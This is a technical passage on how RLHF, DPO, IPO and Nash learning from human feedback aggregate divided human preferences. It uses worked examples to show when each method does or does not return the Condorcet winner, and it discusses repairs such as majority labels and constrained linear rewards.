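The proof assumes that the loss has a minimum at finite scores. It has none if one group of responses wins every vote against the rest, because widening the gap between the groups then always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, guarantee a single finite minimum by adding a small penalty proportional to the sum of the squared scores. If the developers sample all pairs equally often, the learned scores still rank responses by Borda score, because the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to f(r(y)) and the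 sum still increases with r(y).

The result predates language models. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation that sets predicted averages equal to actual ones to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did in 1957. All three works assumed that real preferences follow the model, so there was no compromise to explain. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement in 2009. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the theorem for RLHF, where the data mix votes from people with different tastes and the reward model has no information about who cast each vote.

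In practice, a reward model is a neural network whose parameters tie the scores of different responses together, so it only approximates the unrestricted fit. The approximation can be worse than Borda. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and colleagues about rewards that are weighted sums of fixed features. For some populations, such a fit gives one response a lower reward than another, even though every labeler prefers the first.

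### The fit on the five labelers' votes

Suppose the developers compare each pair of the three responses equally often. Each response's shares of the votes against its two rivals then add up to twice its Borda score, which is 1.4 for y1, 1.2 for y3 and 0.4 for y2. At the minimum, the predicted shares must have the same sums:

- σ(r(y1) − r(y2)) + σ(r(y1) − r(y3)) = 1.4
- σ(r(y3) − r(y1)) + σ(r(y3) − r(y2)) = 1.2
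- σ(r(y2) − r(y1)) + σ(r(y2) − r(y3)) = 0.4

Only the gaps between scores matter, so we can let the scores sum to zero. The solution is then about 0.62 for y1, 0.31 for y3 and −0.93 for y2. The predictions that follow from these scores differ from the votes on every pair:

| | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| y1 over y2 | 100% | 82% |
| y3 over y2 | 60% | 78% |
| y1 over y3 | 40% | 58% |

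Each prediction is off by about 18 percentage points. The two errors for any one response cancel, and the first-order condition requires nothing more. Only the third error matters, because it reverses the majority.

The reversal comes from the comparisons with y2. All five labelers prefer y1 to y2, which pushes y1's score far above y2's. Only three of five prefer y3 to y2, and a 60 to 40 split corresponds to a score gap of just 0.41. Together, these two comparisons suggest that y1 is much better than y3. The direct vote between y1 and y3 favors y3, but by a small margin, and the loss gives it no special weight. Forcing y1 and y3 to have equal scores would improve the prediction for their direct contest but worsen the predictions for both contests with y2, and the total loss would be slightly higher.

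Once the scores are fixed, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty has a known formula:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the limit of small τ, RLHF therefore settles on y1. Liu and colleagues use these votes to prove that RLHF is not Condorcet consistent.

This failure comes from the Bradley-Terry loss, which is lower for an incorrect reward model than for a correct one, and not from giving each response a single number. Scores of 3 for y3, 2 for y1 and 1 for y2 agree with every majority here. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, such scores exist exactly when the majorities contain no cycle.

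A Condorcet winner never gets the lowest fitted reward, because its Borda score is always above the mean. Likewise, a response that loses to every other response never gets the highest, because its score is always below the mean.

A Condorcet winner also always receives the top reward if its majority over each rival is large enough. Let p be the share of labelers who prefer the winner y* to some rival y, and suppose that every labeler has a consistent ranking. Labelers who prefer y* to y also prefer y* to every response they rank below y. Only the other 1 − p of the labelers can help y do better than y* against a third response, so y's lead there is at most 1 − p. Adding up all the comparisons for n equally sampled responses shows that y can overtake y* only if p is below (n − 1)/n. More than two thirds of the votes against each rival is therefore enough with three responses, more than 90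 percent with ten, and more than 99 percent with a hundred. With many responses, this guarantee is of little use on questions where people really disagree.

### How the choice of comparisons changes the result

The Borda score depends on μ, so the developers' sampling can decide which response RLHF returns. Write μ1, μ2 and μ3 for the probabilities of drawing y1, y2 and y3 as an opponent. Then

Borda(y1) = 0.5 · μ1 + 1 · μ2 + 0.4 · μ3

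Borda(y3) = 0.6 · μ1 + 0.6 · μ2 + 0.5 · μ3

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves 0.4 · μ2 − 0.1 · (μ1 + μ3). Since μ1 + μ3 = 1 − μ2, this equals 0.5 · μ2 − 0.1, which is positive exactly when μ2 is above the 20 percent threshold mentioned earlier. Equal sampling gives y2 a third of the draws, so the reward model ranks y1 first.

The same calculation works for any winner y* and rival y. Suppose y* wins a share 1/2 + d of its comparisons with y, opponents other than these two make up a fraction m of the draws, and y's average win rate against those opponents is g higher than y*'s. Then y gets the higher reward when m · g > (1 − m) · d. When y* has only a narrow majority over y, d is small, so even a few weak responses in the data can give y the higher reward.

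*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a few samples of a third response are enough to make the fitted ranking miss the Condorcet winner. Half of the users assign rewards of 6, 1 and 4 to responses a, b and c, and the other half assign 3, 9 and 4. Each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Response b is the Condorcet winner, with 50.2 percent of the vote against a and 52.0 percent against c. It also has the highest average reward, 5 compared with 4.5 for a and 4 for c. But a does better than b against c, with 57.5 percent. If a and b split the remaining samples evenly, the fitted ranking puts b first when c makes up 2 percent of the samples, but a first when c makes up 4 percent. The switch happens at about 3.7 percent, and collecting more data doesn't remove it.

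The noise in people's answers can also change which response comes first. With equal sampling, a comes first in this example. If every user's choices become noisier, so that a reward gap of 2 has the effect that a gap of 1 had before, b comes first, even though nobody's opinion of the three responses has changed.

Shirali and colleagues also found this sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people. Respondents said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, choosing one of four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated how three political groups valued the four answers and computed Borda scores from the estimates. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability away from an equal split was enough to change which answer came first.

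So far the two responses in each comparison have been independent draws from one distribution. Real datasets often compare some pairs heavily and leave others out, and then the fit need not follow any Borda ranking. Xiao and colleagues note that the first proof that reward modeling can contradict a consistent set of majorities, by Noothigattu and colleagues (2020), used unequal numbers of comparisons. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses the three-group cycle to show how much a missing pair can matter. If the data omit y1 against y3, they show only that y1 beats y2 and y2 beats y3, so the fit ranks y1 first. Omitting y1 against y2 puts y2 first, and omitting y2 against y3 puts y3 first. The cycle has no Condorcet winner for these rankings to miss, but the choice of data determines which response comes first when the labelers' preferences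 do not.

Leaving out a pair can also help the fit rank the Condorcet winner first. If the developers never compare y1 with y2 in the five-labeler example, the fit matches the other two pairwise votes exactly and scores the winner, y3, 0.41 above each rival.

### DPO has the same optimum

Training a policy against a reward model by reinforcement learning is hard to tune. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on the comparisons instead. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a given reward and solves it for the reward:

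r(y) − r(z) = τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ · log(π(z)/π_ref(z))

The unknown Z cancels because it is the same for both responses. So every policy that gives each response a nonzero probability implies a set of scores, and vice versa. DPO replaces the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry loss with the right-hand side of this equation, and adjusts the policy to minimize that loss.

When the policy is unrestricted, DPO minimizes the same loss as RLHF's reward model over the same set of possible scores, so it finds the same scores, which are 0.62, 0.31 and −0.93 for the five labelers with equal sampling. Its optimal policy is therefore the one RLHF would reach with the same τ. In effect, DPO maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty, for a reward that ranks responses by Borda score, without building a reward model. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any sampling distribution, DPO multiplies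 the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that increases with the response's Borda score.

DPO is therefore not Condorcet consistent. In the five-labeler example, it returns y1 under equal sampling as τ goes to zero, and the 20 percent threshold is the same. DPO and RLHF can differ in practice because neither reaches its optimum, but replacing one with the other doesn't change the voting rule.

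### IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption but keeps the average

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed IPO to avoid relying on the Bradley-Terry model. As the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains, they began with a general objective, to maximize

average of Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) − τ · KL(π, π_ref)

where the policy produces y, the opponent z comes from a fixed distribution μ, and Ψ is a function that the designer chooses. If Ψ(q) is log(q/(1 − q)) and preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, Ψ(P(y ≻ z)) is simply r(y) − r(z), and the objective becomes that of RLHF. This choice has a drawback. When all labelers prefer y to z, Ψ is infinite, and no KL penalty can stop the policy from abandoning z. The survey reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO overfitted in this way and IPO did not.

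IPO takes Ψ(q) = q, the identity function that gives the method its name. It therefore maximizes the policy's average share of the votes against opponents from μ, minus the KL penalty. For a single response, this average share is its Borda score. The best policy gives each response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(Borda(y)/τ), and as τ goes to zero, it always returns the response with the highest Borda score.

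In practice, IPO trains on recorded comparisons with a squared loss. Write h(y) for τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For a comparison in which a labeler preferred y to z, the loss is

(h(y) − h(z) − 1/2)²

To see that this loss has the same optimum, take all the comparisons between y and z. A share P(y ≻ z) of them pull h(y) − h(z) toward 1/2, and the rest pull it toward −1/2. Averaging the two squares gives

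(h(y) − h(z))² − (2 · P(y ≻ z) − 1) · (h(y) − h(z)) + 1/4

For this pair alone, the best value of h(y) − h(z) would be P(y ≻ z) − 1/2. With many pairs these values usually conflict. Suppose both responses in each comparison are independent draws from μ. Setting the derivative with respect to h(y) to zero, as in the proof for Bradley-Terry, gives

h(y) − (average of h over μ) = Borda(y) − 1/2

So h(y) equals the Borda score apart from a constant. The Bradley-Terry fit recovers only the order of the Borda scores, while IPO recovers the scores themselves.

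For the five labelers' votes with equal sampling, the gap in h between y1 and y3 under IPO is (1.4 − 1.2)/3, or about 0.07, compared with a reward gap of 0.31 under DPO. IPO therefore moves the policy less for a given τ. If the reference model produces all three responses equally often and τ is 0.1, DPO's ideal policy returns y1 about 96 percent of the time and IPO's about 65 percent. Both policies favor y1, the wrong response, and their probability of returning it approaches 1 as τ goes to zero.

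IPO is not Condorcet consistent either, even though it makes no assumption about how preferences arise. It sets Ψ to the identity function, which keeps the size of each majority, so y1's unanimous win over y2 can again make up for its loss to y3. If Ψ recorded only whether a share is above 1/2, the Condorcet winner would come first. Training on majority-vote labels uses this idea.

### Offline and online comparisons

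All these results assume that μ stays fixed while the policy changes. This holds in offline training, where developers collect the comparisons once, often between responses from the reference model or other models. In online training, the current policy generates new responses, labelers or a model used in their place compare them, and the next update uses the new comparisons. Standard RLHF is offline in this sense because, although it samples from the current policy in the last stage, it scores those samples with a reward model fitted to the old comparisons.

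Collecting new comparisons can change which response RLHF favors. Suppose the first round of RLHF on the five labelers' votes uses equal sampling, τ = 0.1 and a reference model that produces each response a third of the time. The resulting policy returns y1 about 96 percent of the time, y3 about 4 percent and y2 almost never. The developers then draw new pairs from this policy and fit a new reward model. The weak response y2, which had lifted y1 above y3, now makes up far less than 20 percent of the samples, so y3 gets the higher reward. Retraining from the same reference model yields a policy that returns y3 about 98 percent of the time.

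If a policy nearly always returns the same response, that response's Borda score against the policy's own samples is about 1/2. Any response that beats it by majority scores more than 1/2 and gets a higher reward in the next fit. Without ties, a Condorcet winner is therefore the only single response that can keep first place once the data come from the policy itself. Repeated refitting may still fail to reach the winner, since the policy may stop producing it before enough comparisons have accumulated. Replacing IPO's fixed opponent with the current policy makes the policy play a game against itself, and Pásztor and colleagues list online IPO among the methods that aim for an equilibrium.

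### When RLHF does return the winner

Liu and colleagues prove that RLHF returns the Condorcet winner, in the limit of small τ, when the population's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and there are no ties. At the true scores, every predicted share equals the actual share, so every term of the sum in the derivative above is zero. The fit therefore recovers the true scores whatever μ is, and the winner has the highest score. The same result holds for DPO because it has the same optimum. IPO's top response is also the winner in this case, because the winner has the highest Borda score.

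The condition applies to the population as a whole, and it can fail even if the Bradley-Terry model describes each person perfectly. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley-Terry populations is not in general a Bradley-Terry population. In their example with responses a, b and c, both types of user follow Bradley-Terry, but their combined votes do not.

Even a consistent majority ranking does not guarantee that RLHF returns the winner. The five labelers' majorities rank y3 above y1 and y1 above y2, yet RLHF misses y3. A ranking determines only which response in each pair gets more than half the votes, whereas the Bradley-Terry model also restricts the sizes of the shares, because the odds must multiply along the ranking. If y3 gets 60 percent against y1 and y1 gets 90 percent against y2, the odds are 1.5 and 9, so y3's odds against y2 must be 13.5, or about 93 percent. The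 five labelers' votes do not fit the model, because y1 gets 100 percent against y2 while y3, which beats y1, gets only 60 percent against y2.

RLHF can return the winner under a weaker condition than Bradley-Terry. Suppose the winner y* does at least as well as every other response y against each opponent z, so that P(y* ≻ z) ≥ P(y ≻ z). Then y* has the highest Borda score under every μ, because averaging over opponents preserves this advantage and the direct contest between y* and y makes it strict. Conversely, if some response y does better than y* against even one opponent z, y gets a higher Borda score than y* when z is drawn often enough. When pairs are drawn independently from one distribution, the condition is therefore necessary and sufficient for RLHF to return the winner whatever that distribution is.

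The five labelers' votes fail the condition because of one opponent, y2, against which y1 gets 100 percent of the votes and y3 gets 60. The data may instead record each contest as all or nothing, either because only one labeler judged each pair or because the developers replaced the votes with the majority's choice. A response that wins every recorded contest then has 100 percent against every opponent, so the condition holds.

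## How to make a reward model rank the winner first

The simplest repair changes only the data. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing multiple labelers' votes on the same pair with a single label for the majority's choice, then fitting the Bradley-Terry model as usual. A 5 to 0 vote then counts the same as a 3 to 2 vote, which removes y1's advantage over y3.

### Fitting to majority labels

Let M(y, z) be 1 if y beats z by majority and 0 if z beats y, and assume that there are no ties. The Copeland score C(y) is the number of responses that y beats. If the developers use every pair equally often, the loss is the sum of −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over all pairs in which y beats z. The derivative with respect to one score has the same form as in the proof for Borda, with M in place of P. Setting it to zero gives

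Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) = C(y)

If we add σ(0) = 1/2 to the left side, as the term for y against itself, the left side becomes the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. The fitted rewards therefore put the responses in the same order as their Copeland scores. A Condorcet winner comes first because it has n − 1 wins, while every other response lost to it and so has at most n − 2.

A Condorcet winner wins all its majority labels, so raising its score always lowers the loss a little further, and the fit never converges.

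The small penalty on squared scores that guarantees a minimum for the ordinary fit works here too. If the developers add (λ/2) · Σ r(y)² to the loss, the condition becomes

λ · r(y) + Σ_{z≠y} σ(r(y) − r(z)) = C(y)

The order is the same for every positive λ. For the five labelers' votes the scores are:

| λ | y3 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0 | −1.76 |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 0 | −3.39 |
| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0 | −5.25 |

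The proof relies on equal sampling. If the winner appears in only a few comparisons, the penalty can keep its score near zero while a rival that appears in many comparisons gets a higher score. A small enough λ prevents this, as long as the data compare the winner with every other response.

The ranking y3, y1, y2 agrees with every majority. Whenever such a ranking exists, its responses have n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to zero wins, so the fit reproduces it. The fit also respects unanimous preferences when each labeler has a consistent ranking. If everyone prefers y to z, then y beats z and everything that z beats, so y has at least one more win than z. The repaired method therefore has all four properties used earlier to assess standard reward modeling. On the four-response table with a cycle, it puts y4 first with three wins and gives the other three equal scores, since each has one win.

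The drawback is that the rewards no longer reflect how divided the labelers were, so a prompt on which people split 51 to 49 affects the policy as much as one on which they split 99 to 1. The reward gap of 1.76 between y3 and y1 comes from λ, and it would be the same if all five labelers had preferred y3. With τ = 1 and a reference model that produces the three responses equally often, the policy returns y3 about 83 percent of the time for λ = 0.1 and 97 percent for λ = 0.01.

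### One label per pair

Most preference datasets contain only one label for each pair. That label is also the majority label, so standard reward modeling on such data is already the repaired method. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF is Condorcet consistent when each pair has only one label. They offer this theorem to explain why RLHF works well in practice even though its reward modeling step fails nearly every standard property of a voting rule.

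The theorem applies to the winner of the recorded labels, which may not be the population's winner. Suppose that 60 percent of the population prefers y* to each rival and that the developers draw a new labeler for each pair. Then y* wins all its recorded comparisons with probability 0.6^(n−1), which is 22 percent for four responses and 1.7 percent for nine. With four responses, that is also its probability of coming first outright, because if it lost a comparison, the other three responses would share at least four of the six wins, and one of them would have at least two. With nine responses, y* can lose a few comparisons and still have the most wins, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will come first.

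Asking more people and taking the majority helps, though slowly when the votes are this close:

| Labelers per pair | One label matches the population's majority | y* wins all contests, 4 responses | y* wins all contests, 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 22% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% | 4.7% |
| 21 | 83% | 56% | 22% |
| 101 | 98% | 94% | 84% |

When each pair of responses gets one label, a response's expected number of recorded wins is the sum of its vote shares against its rivals. This sum is n − 1 times its Borda score under equal sampling, so y1 has the most expected wins in the five-labeler example. RLHF with one label per pair applies Copeland's rule to the labels, which amounts to a noisy form of Borda's rule on people's preferences.

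When one labeler ranks a whole list of responses, as in the OpenAI procedure with four to nine responses per prompt, that labeler's favorite wins all its recorded comparisons. If the labeler is chosen at random from the five, the fitted reward model ranks y3 first 60 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent when each pair gets a new labeler. In the 21-voter election, where the Condorcet winner C has only 6 first places, the model ranks C first 29 percent of the time with a single labeler and 22 percent with a new labeler for each pair.

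Another difficulty is that reward models don't fit each prompt separately. As Halpern and colleagues note, they have to generalize across prompts and responses from a sparse sample. Suppose a dataset has a thousand prompts that ask for nearly the same thing, each with one labeled pair that offers the same choice, and 600 of the labels favor the first option. A reward model that treats these prompts alike will predict that the first option is preferred about 60 percent of the time, as if a thousand people had voted on one pair. Its scores then follow the Borda pattern again. To behave as the theorem assumes, it would have to fit each of the thousand labels separately, including the 400 that disagree with the majority. Developers try to avoid such overfitting, and *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) lists several works that treat it as a defect to correct.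 The theorem therefore applies best to reward models that generalize poorly.

The theorem offers only a modest explanation of RLHF's success. When each pair has one label, an unrestricted reward model ranks first any response that wins all its labeled comparisons, so errors come from sampling the labelers rather than from the fit. But a simpler explanation for RLHF's success is that people often agree. If 95 percent prefer y* to each of eight rivals, it wins all eight single-label contests 66 percent of the time. Majorities that large also put the winner first under the ordinary fit with many labels per pair, because Borda and Condorcet then agree. The theorem would matter most on prompts where people are divided, but on those prompts the winner in the labels is a poor guide to the winner in the population.

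### Losses that imitate other voting rules

Developers can also keep the individual votes and change the loss function. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents two smooth losses for this purpose, one modeled on Kemeny's rule and the other on Copeland's.

Kemeny's rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes. It is Condorcet consistent because moving the winner to the top of a ranking changes only its contests with the responses that were above it, and it has a majority in each of those, so the move reduces the number of contradicted votes. Among the five labelers' 15 pairwise votes, the ranking y3, y1, y2 contradicts 4 and the Borda ranking y1, y3, y2 contradicts 5. The smooth version of the rule assigns each vote a loss of σ(−Δ/t), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's and t is a smoothing constant. The loss is near 0 when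 the scores clearly agree with the vote and near 1 when they clearly disagree, so for small t the total is close to the number of contradicted votes.

The Copeland version charges

−s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ², where s(Δ) = tanh(β · (σ(Δ/t) − 1/2))

The function s rises steeply around zero and then flattens, so a wide lead counts for only slightly more than a narrow one. As with majority labels, the quadratic term keeps the scores finite.

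An and colleagues prove two results about this loss, but neither establishes that it ranks the Condorcet winner first. First, for a single pair considered alone, the best score gap favors the majority's choice. The Bradley-Terry loss has that property too, as they point out, and it still misses the winner when fitted to several pairs at once. Second, in a limit, the average of s over a response's opponents becomes its number of wins minus its number of losses. But these wins are determined by the fitted scores, so the response with the highest score wins every comparison regardless of what the labelers preferred.

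Averaged over the labelers, the loss for each pair is −(2 · P(y ≻ z) − 1) · s(Δ) + (λ/2) · Δ². When λ is large, the gaps stay small and s is nearly a straight line, so the loss has the form of IPO's squared loss and the scores follow Borda. When λ is close to zero, the gaps grow until s is nearly a step, and minimizing the loss amounts to minimizing the number of contradicted votes, which is again Kemeny's rule rather than Copeland's. Both limits appear in the five-labeler example. With β = 4, t = 1 and equal sampling, y3 comes first if λ is below about 0.37, and y1 comes first if it is above.

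So this loss returns the winner only if the penalty is weak enough, whereas majority labels with equal sampling return it for any penalty. The difference matters in practice because, as An and colleagues note, the penalty may be weight decay, a KL term or early stopping, and a developer who relies on early stopping doesn't choose a λ. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026), a review of the field, warns that soft constraints may fail silently. Training may also be slow to correct a pair that the model has badly wrong, because s is flat there and the vote produces almost no gradient.

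### Reward models that cannot produce every ranking

So far, the reward model could give each response any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models with restricted scores. In its linear social choice model, each prompt-response pair has a fixed list of d numbers x(y), called its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · x(y). This resembles a language model in which developers train only the final layer. Each labeler's preferences also come from some weighted sum of these features.

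Some rankings are then impossible. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can only rise or fall along the line, so the middle response can never come first. The same can happen to a Condorcet winner, even when every labeler's preferences are linear. Take four responses with two features each, and three labelers with weights (2, −1), (−1, 2) and (−1, −1):

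| Response | Features | First labeler | Second labeler | Third labeler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| b | (0, 1) | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| c | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| d | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each labeler has a different favorite, and all three rank d second. Changing the weights slightly breaks the ties for last place. Response d beats each of the others 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the features of a, b and c add up to zero, so their scores under any linear reward do too. This means at least one of them scores no lower than d, so no linear reward can rank d above all three.

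Ge and colleagues therefore use a weaker version of pairwise majority consistency, which applies only when some linear reward can produce the ranking that agrees with every majority. More features make this more likely. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, prove that a linear reward can produce every ranking of up to d + 1 responses if their features are in general position, meaning that there are no accidental alignments among them. A few responses to one prompt would easily fall within that limit. But a reward model uses the same θ for every prompt, so the limit applies to all the responses in the dataset together.

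### Why the best fit can be wrong

Even when a linear reward could rank the responses correctly, fitting may not find it. Ge and colleagues prove that if a loss on individual votes is convex and meets mild conditions, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, any rule that minimizes it fails both pairwise majority consistency and Pareto optimality.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the length of θ, which forces a trade-off between comparisons. Their example has one labeler and three responses, and limits θ to length 1. Reversing the votes in it moves the mistake to first place. Let a have features (1, 0), b (0, 0) and c (−0.01, 0.01), and let the labeler's weights be (−0.5, −1). The labeler's scores are −0.5 for a, 0 for b and −0.005 for c, so b narrowly beats c. Two of the three comparisons involve a, which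 lies far from b and c, and their loss is lowest when θ points almost exactly along (−1, 0). The comparison between b and c adds almost the same loss whichever of them ranks higher. The fitted model therefore gives c a score of about 0.01 and b a score of 0, and ranks c first, although the only labeler prefers b.

The limit on scores need not be explicit. When labelers disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the training loss, because the model then assigns a very low probability to some of the recorded votes. Disagreement about many pairs keeps all the scores small, so the model captures small differences between similar responses poorly.

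The problem remains with a more flexible reward model. For polynomials of any fixed degree k, Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example with three labelers and k(k + 1) + 2 responses (8 for degree 2, 112 for degree 10) in which the best fit reverses a unanimous preference. Two of the labelers share one ranking, and the third agrees with them about only one pair. In the published construction, this pair is at the bottom of the majority's ranking, so the Condorcet winner still comes first. Reversing every vote reverses the best-fitting scores and moves the pair to the top. The fit then ranks the winner second, behind a response that all three labelers like less.

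Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result about unanimous preferences for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least 2 and suitably bounded weights, and they conjecture that it extends to transformers. Each theorem relies on data constructed to make a reward model of a given size fail, and a larger model could fit the same data. These worst-case results rule out a guarantee, but they don't show how often real reward models go wrong.

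Better data can restore part of the guarantee. A comparison between two responses has a direction and a length in feature space, and only the direction affects which response a labeler with linear preferences chooses. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, have equal length, and come from labelers of whom at least two differ. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the lengths vary. Developers can equalize the lengths by rescaling the features in each comparison, but covering the directions evenly may require reweighting or new data.

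Even with ideal data, a fitted reward model can fail to rank the majority's choice first. Suppose 51 percent of labelers care only about the first feature and 49 percent only about the second. The fitted θ weights the two features almost equally, whereas pairwise majority consistency requires it to follow the 51 percent alone and to switch sides completely if two percent of people change their minds. With candidates (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.9), the first is the Condorcet winner by 51 to 49, but the fitted model ranks the second higher. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the requirement is desirable here, and this case supports them, because under the fitted ranking the majority gives up only a tenth of what it wants and the minority gets nine tenths instead of nothing.

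### Enforcing the order directly

Majority labels help less when the reward is linear. Ge and colleagues find that losses that count only the majority's choice on each pair reproduce the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can. But they prove that any linear rule that uses only the majorities must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. A majority label is the same whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2, so a linear reward that cannot satisfy all the labels may violate a unanimous preference instead of a narrow one.

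Their alternative, Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, builds the ranking from the top. For each position, it tries the remaining responses in order of Copeland score and accepts the first one for which some linear reward agrees with the positions already filled, the new placement and all unanimous preferences. The method satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. If a majority of labelers rank the same response first, the method does too, because the reward weights of any one of those labelers meet all the conditions. The method tries a Condorcet winner first, but in the four-response example no linear reward can put the winner, d, on top, so it moves on to another response.

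Nasipuri and colleagues identify two drawbacks. The method can require on the order of m² linear programs for m responses. It also assumes that every labeler's preferences are linear, and if no linear reward satisfies all the unanimous preferences, it returns nothing. They instead let each response depart from the linear formula:

r(y) = θ · x(y) + ε(y)

The slack ε(y) is a separate correction for each response. One linear program finds the θ and ε with the smallest total slack, Σ |ε(y)|, while keeping the preferred response in each majority contest at least η above the other in score. Each weight in θ must lie between −1 and 1, since otherwise the program could meet any margin by scaling up θ.

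If the majorities contain a cycle, no scores can satisfy all these constraints. The program then orders the responses by their number of losses and drops each constraint that contradicts this order. A Condorcet winner has no losses, so it comes first in the order and keeps all its constraints, and the resulting reward ranks it first. In the four-response table, this response is y4. A simpler version that drops every majority constraint when it finds a cycle would not rank y4 first, and Nasipuri and colleagues use a similar example to show that this version is not Condorcet consistent.

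The slack ε is defined only for responses in the training data, but a trained language model writes new ones. Developers can score those only with the linear part, θ · x(y), so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A second program therefore adds a penalty on θ for each pair on which the linear part falls short of the margin η, in proportion to the shortfall. It allows more slack in order to improve the linear part.

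Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project on democratic deliberation in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements, and represented each statement by 768 features from a separate text model. The linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed 17.51 percent of the majority preferences, and the second program reversed 1.39 percent. They report a reduction of 16.12 percent, but this is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 92 percent.

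The advantage depends heavily on the number of features:

| Features | All pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | All pairs reversed, second program | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley-Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, second program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 25.7% | 23.5% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 250 | 23.9% | 20.6% | 6.3% | 8.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 5.1% |
| 768 | 17.5% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

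These rates are for the same pairs the methods were fitted to. Four statements per question give at most 3,000 pairs, so 768 adjustable weights can match most of them without learning anything that applies to new statements. With fewer features the gap narrows, and Bradley-Terry does better on the unanimous pairs. This is consistent with how the methods count votes, since the Bradley-Terry loss gives a 5 to 0 result more weight than a 3 to 2 result, while the program weights them equally.

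The comparison favors the program in two other ways. First, both methods had to obey the same limits on θ. Such limits can cause reversals in a Bradley-Terry fit, but the program required a margin of only 0.00001 and so had little need for large weights. Second, the program trained on majority preferences, which were also used for testing, while the Bradley-Terry fit trained on individual votes. Nasipuri and colleagues did not fit a Bradley-Terry model to majority labels, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from the labels alone.

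## Why preference games return the winner

Every fix described so far keeps the reward model and changes its data, its loss or the constraints on its scores. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), proposed by Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces the scores with a game between two policies, in which a policy wins when labelers prefer its response. If a Condorcet winning response exists, a policy that sometimes returns anything else loses on average to one that always returns the winner, so the game's only solution is to always return the winner.

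### The game and its equilibrium

Two players each choose a policy for the same prompt. Each policy produces one response, and a randomly chosen labeler picks the better of the two. The first player's payoff is the probability of being picked:

P(π ≻ π') = Σ π(y) · π'(z) · P(y ≻ z)

The sum runs over all pairs of responses, and a response compared with itself counts as 1/2. The second player gets the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). Game theorists call this kind of game zero-sum because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

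A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies such that neither player can get a higher payoff by changing policy alone. The equilibrium policy may be pure, which means that it always returns the same response, or mixed, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each player should choose each move a third of the time. NLHF looks for the policy with the best guarantee against any opponent:

max over π of min over π' of P(π ≻ π')

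In a zero-sum game, the policies that solve this problem are exactly the first player's equilibrium policies. Here either player can secure 1/2 by copying the other, so both get 1/2 at an equilibrium. An equilibrium policy is therefore one that gets at least 1/2 against every response.

In practice, each player's objective also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model. As with RLHF, the theoretical result holds in the limit where the penalty's weight goes to zero. The shares P(y ≻ z) come from a preference model, a network that takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. Some developers instead ask an existing language model to judge the pair. Either can represent votes that no set of scores reproduces, including cycles and the votes of the five labelers.

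### The proof in both directions

The stability argument for requiring the winner also proves that NLHF is Condorcet consistent. Any policy that sometimes returns something other than the Condorcet winning response y* wins less than half the time against a model that always returns y*, so it is not an equilibrium policy. Always returning y* wins at least half the time against every response. It is therefore the only equilibrium policy, so NLHF returns y*.

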